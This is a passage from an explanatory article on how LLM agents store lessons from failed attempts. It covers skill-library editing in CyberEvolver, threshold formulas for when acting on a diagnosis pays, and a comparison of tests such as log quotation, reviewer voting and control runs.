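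A false lesson does lasting harm only if it stays in memory, and CyberEvolver rarely deletes skills from its library. The editing model's prompts include an instruction to remove poor skills, but rank deletion last, after merging, improving and creating skills. The damage is probably limited because each search makes at most three rounds of edits, and abandoning a variant also discards its library. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether removing old skills would have helped.

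Libraries don't have to grow this way. In *SkillNEO* (2026), the editing model can propose removing a skill that misleads the agent. The removal must be its only edit, which makes the effect easier to measure. *Skill-R1* (2026) reports that its skills began as broad reference documents, soon shrank to short routines, and then gained rules for specific recurring failures.

Fan and colleagues describe two failed searches. In one, the early diagnoses were wrong about the obstacle, and the edits helped the agent search more carefully under the same mistaken assumption. A later version corrected the mistake, but the search ended before any version could complete the task within the 30-step limit.

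In the other search, the target kept crashing. The agent blamed each crash on its choice of technique, but the problem was how it delivered its requests. A later version found a delivery route that usually kept the target running, but it did not hold that route fixed while varying everything else, so its next results again mixed two possible causes. These are the researchers' readings of two selected cases, so they illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

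### When acting on a diagnosis pays

An agent doesn't need to be certain about a diagnosis before acting on it. Suppose a right diagnosis adds g percentage points to the chance of success, a wrong one costs h points, and q is the share of diagnoses that are right. On average, acting on them pays when

$$qg > (1-q)h, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

With g = 20 and h = 10, q must exceed one third. Acting can therefore be worthwhile even if most diagnoses are wrong.

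Zhu and colleagues' experiment gives rough estimates of h and g. Removing a false lesson raised success from 40% to 55%, so h is about 15 points. Replacing it with a correct one raised success to 65%, so g is about 10 points and q must exceed 60%. Both estimates are uncertain and come from selected cases. In the robot-arm experiment by Xie and colleagues, learning the true cause added 33 to 50 points. If h were still 15 points, q would need to exceed only 23% to 31%.

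Zhao and colleagues checked by hand and estimated q at 47% to 69% for Qwen3.5-27B and 61% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the threshold were 60%, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass narrowly and Qwen3.5-27B would pass in only some settings. The comparison is rough because the checks and the threshold come from different tasks.

Deleting bad lessons promptly lowers the threshold. Suppose a right lesson helps in each of the next n runs, but the system detects and removes a wrong one after a single run. The condition becomes

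$$q > \frac{h}{ng+h}$$

With g = 10, h = 15 and n = 5, deleting a wrong lesson after one run lowers the threshold from 60% to 23%. Without deletion, the lesson does harm h in all five runs. It is hard to tell after one run that a lesson was wrong, because a run can also fail when the lesson is good.

The rule compares a diagnosis with doing nothing. If the agent could reread its earlier trace instead, g should be the gain over rereading, and that gain may be much smaller.

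### Choosing a test

Different tests catch different errors, and each has its own cost.

| Test | What it can expose | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the log | Invented events | A wrong explanation of a real event | Very little |
| State what would refute the diagnosis | A cause that fits any result | Causes nobody thought of | A further probe |
| Ask for a second opinion | One model's mistake, or one unlucky run | Mistakes that the models share | Several runs |
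| Try new tasks | A one-off error treated as a habit | Rare errors | Building the tasks |
| Re-run from the corrected step | The wrong step or cause | Whether the lesson applies elsewhere | Restoring the environment |
| Run without the lesson | A harmful lesson | A false lesson that does no harm | Many runs |
| Keep rival variants | Reliance on one explanation | An error common to all variants | Extra attempts |

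**Quoting the log.** A program can easily check whether a quotation appears in the trace. Dixit and colleagues tried a prompt that made the agent quote the failed step before explaining it. The agent solved two of the 16 repetitive tasks, the same two it solved without memory.

They then had a program extract the failures by finding actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and actions that the agent kept repeating. With this list in the prompt, 86% of the reflections named the right object and the agent solved three tasks. The new prompt also restated the task, which may explain part of the improvement in naming. On four programming problems, the agent gained one solution and lost another with the same approach. The gain came on the first attempt, before the agent had written any reflection, so the method can't have caused it.

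A quotation also can't protect against a wrong explanation of a real event, or against a reply that an opponent faked.

**Stating what would refute the diagnosis.** A diagnosis such as "The service is difficult" fits any result, so it gives the agent nothing to test. In CyberEvolver's second failed search, an ordinary request sent by the same route could have tested the diagnosis. If that request had also crashed the target, the technique was probably not to blame.

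CyberEvolver's prompt already includes an instruction to state a falsifier, a condition that would show the diagnosis is wrong. Fan and colleagues tested the diagnosis only as a whole, so the effect of this instruction is unknown. The condition takes only a sentence to write, but it is useful only if someone runs an extra probe to check it, which takes more work.

**Asking for a second opinion.** Zhu and colleagues propose Execute-Distill-Verify, a method in which two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four traces and proposes one to three lessons. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, and the system stores it only if both approve. Comparing several runs helps separate luck from judgement, since the same decision may fail in one run and succeed in another.

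On one set of proposed lessons, people had labelled 80% as correct. The table shows how different rules for storing them would have performed.

| Rule | Stored lessons that are correct | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ask one reviewer | 90.0–91.7% | 88–90% | 60–68% |
| Require both reviewers | 96.5% | 82% | 88% |
| Pick the same number at random | 80.0% | 68% | 32% |

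One reviewer accepted 40% of the wrong lessons and the other accepted 32%. If their mistakes had been independent, both reviewers would have accepted the same wrong lesson about 13% of the time, and the actual figure was 12%. The two models therefore seem to have made largely different mistakes here. The sample may have been small, though, because the percentages would fit a set of 100 correct lessons and 25 wrong ones, with both reviewers accepting three of the wrong ones.

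The vote had a smaller effect on the agent, raising its success rate on the retail tasks from 87.1% to 88.6%. Adding a similar vote to the four-run version of ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 86.0% to 86.4%. The vote adds about 6% to the tokens used to build the memory. The whole procedure uses 85% more tokens than learning from a single run, mostly because it needs four runs per task.

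The vote also rejects 18% of the correct lessons, so it doesn't always help. With these rejection rates and 80% correct lessons, it helps only if h, the loss from a wrong lesson, is more than about 0.8 times g, the gain from a correct one. With g = 10 and h = 15, the vote raises the average value of a proposed lesson from 5.0 to 6.2 points. With g = 20 and h = 10, it lowers the value from 14.0 to 12.9.

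Voting can't expose an error that every reviewer shares, and nobody reruns the task to check whether the lesson works. Four runs against a silent server would all get no response, and the voters are the same models that made the original attempts. The review prompt also puts stored lessons in the same field as the official rules, so an old false lesson could influence the vote on a new one.

**Re-running from the corrected step** tests a diagnosis by restoring the environment, correcting the suspected mistake and letting the agent continue. In the invented log, that would mean repeating step 2 with a 60-second limit.

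A corrected run may succeed by luck even if the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose it succeeds 70% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 20% if it is wrong. A first success raises an agent's confidence in the diagnosis from 50% to 78%, and a second raises it to 92%. The developer also has to rerun the original step without the correction to estimate the 20% figure.

A correction that changes more than one thing can work for an unexpected reason. Even a clean result applies only to the task tested, so it doesn't justify a general lesson.

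**Running without the lesson.** A control run without the lesson shows whether it helps more than it hurts. In *Honest Lying*, erasing the agent's memory revealed two tasks on which its reflections had hurt its performance. Nakayashiki replaced the lesson with an irrelevant fact, so that the agent had an item in memory in both runs. A further control could replace the lesson with a plain record of the failure, to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of being reminded of the failure.

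Controls need many runs because agents behave partly at random. Detecting a rise in success rate from 40% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 170 runs with the lesson and 170 without it. That many runs is reasonable for a lesson in a shared library but not for a note about one target. The test also measures only whether a lesson helps, so a correct lesson may show no effect because the model already knows it or can't act on it.

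If two explanations are plausible, the developer can give each to a different copy of the agent. On the server in the invented log, one copy would wait 60 seconds and the other would keep varying the request. If one explanation is wrong, only that copy's attempts are wasted.

CyberEvolver's beam search does something similar, but all the variants of one agent start from the same diagnosis. Fan and colleagues compared the edits and found few near-copies. However, they compared the text of the edits, and two very different edits can be based on the same wrong diagnosis. Assigning a different cause to each variant would avoid this problem if one of those causes were correct.
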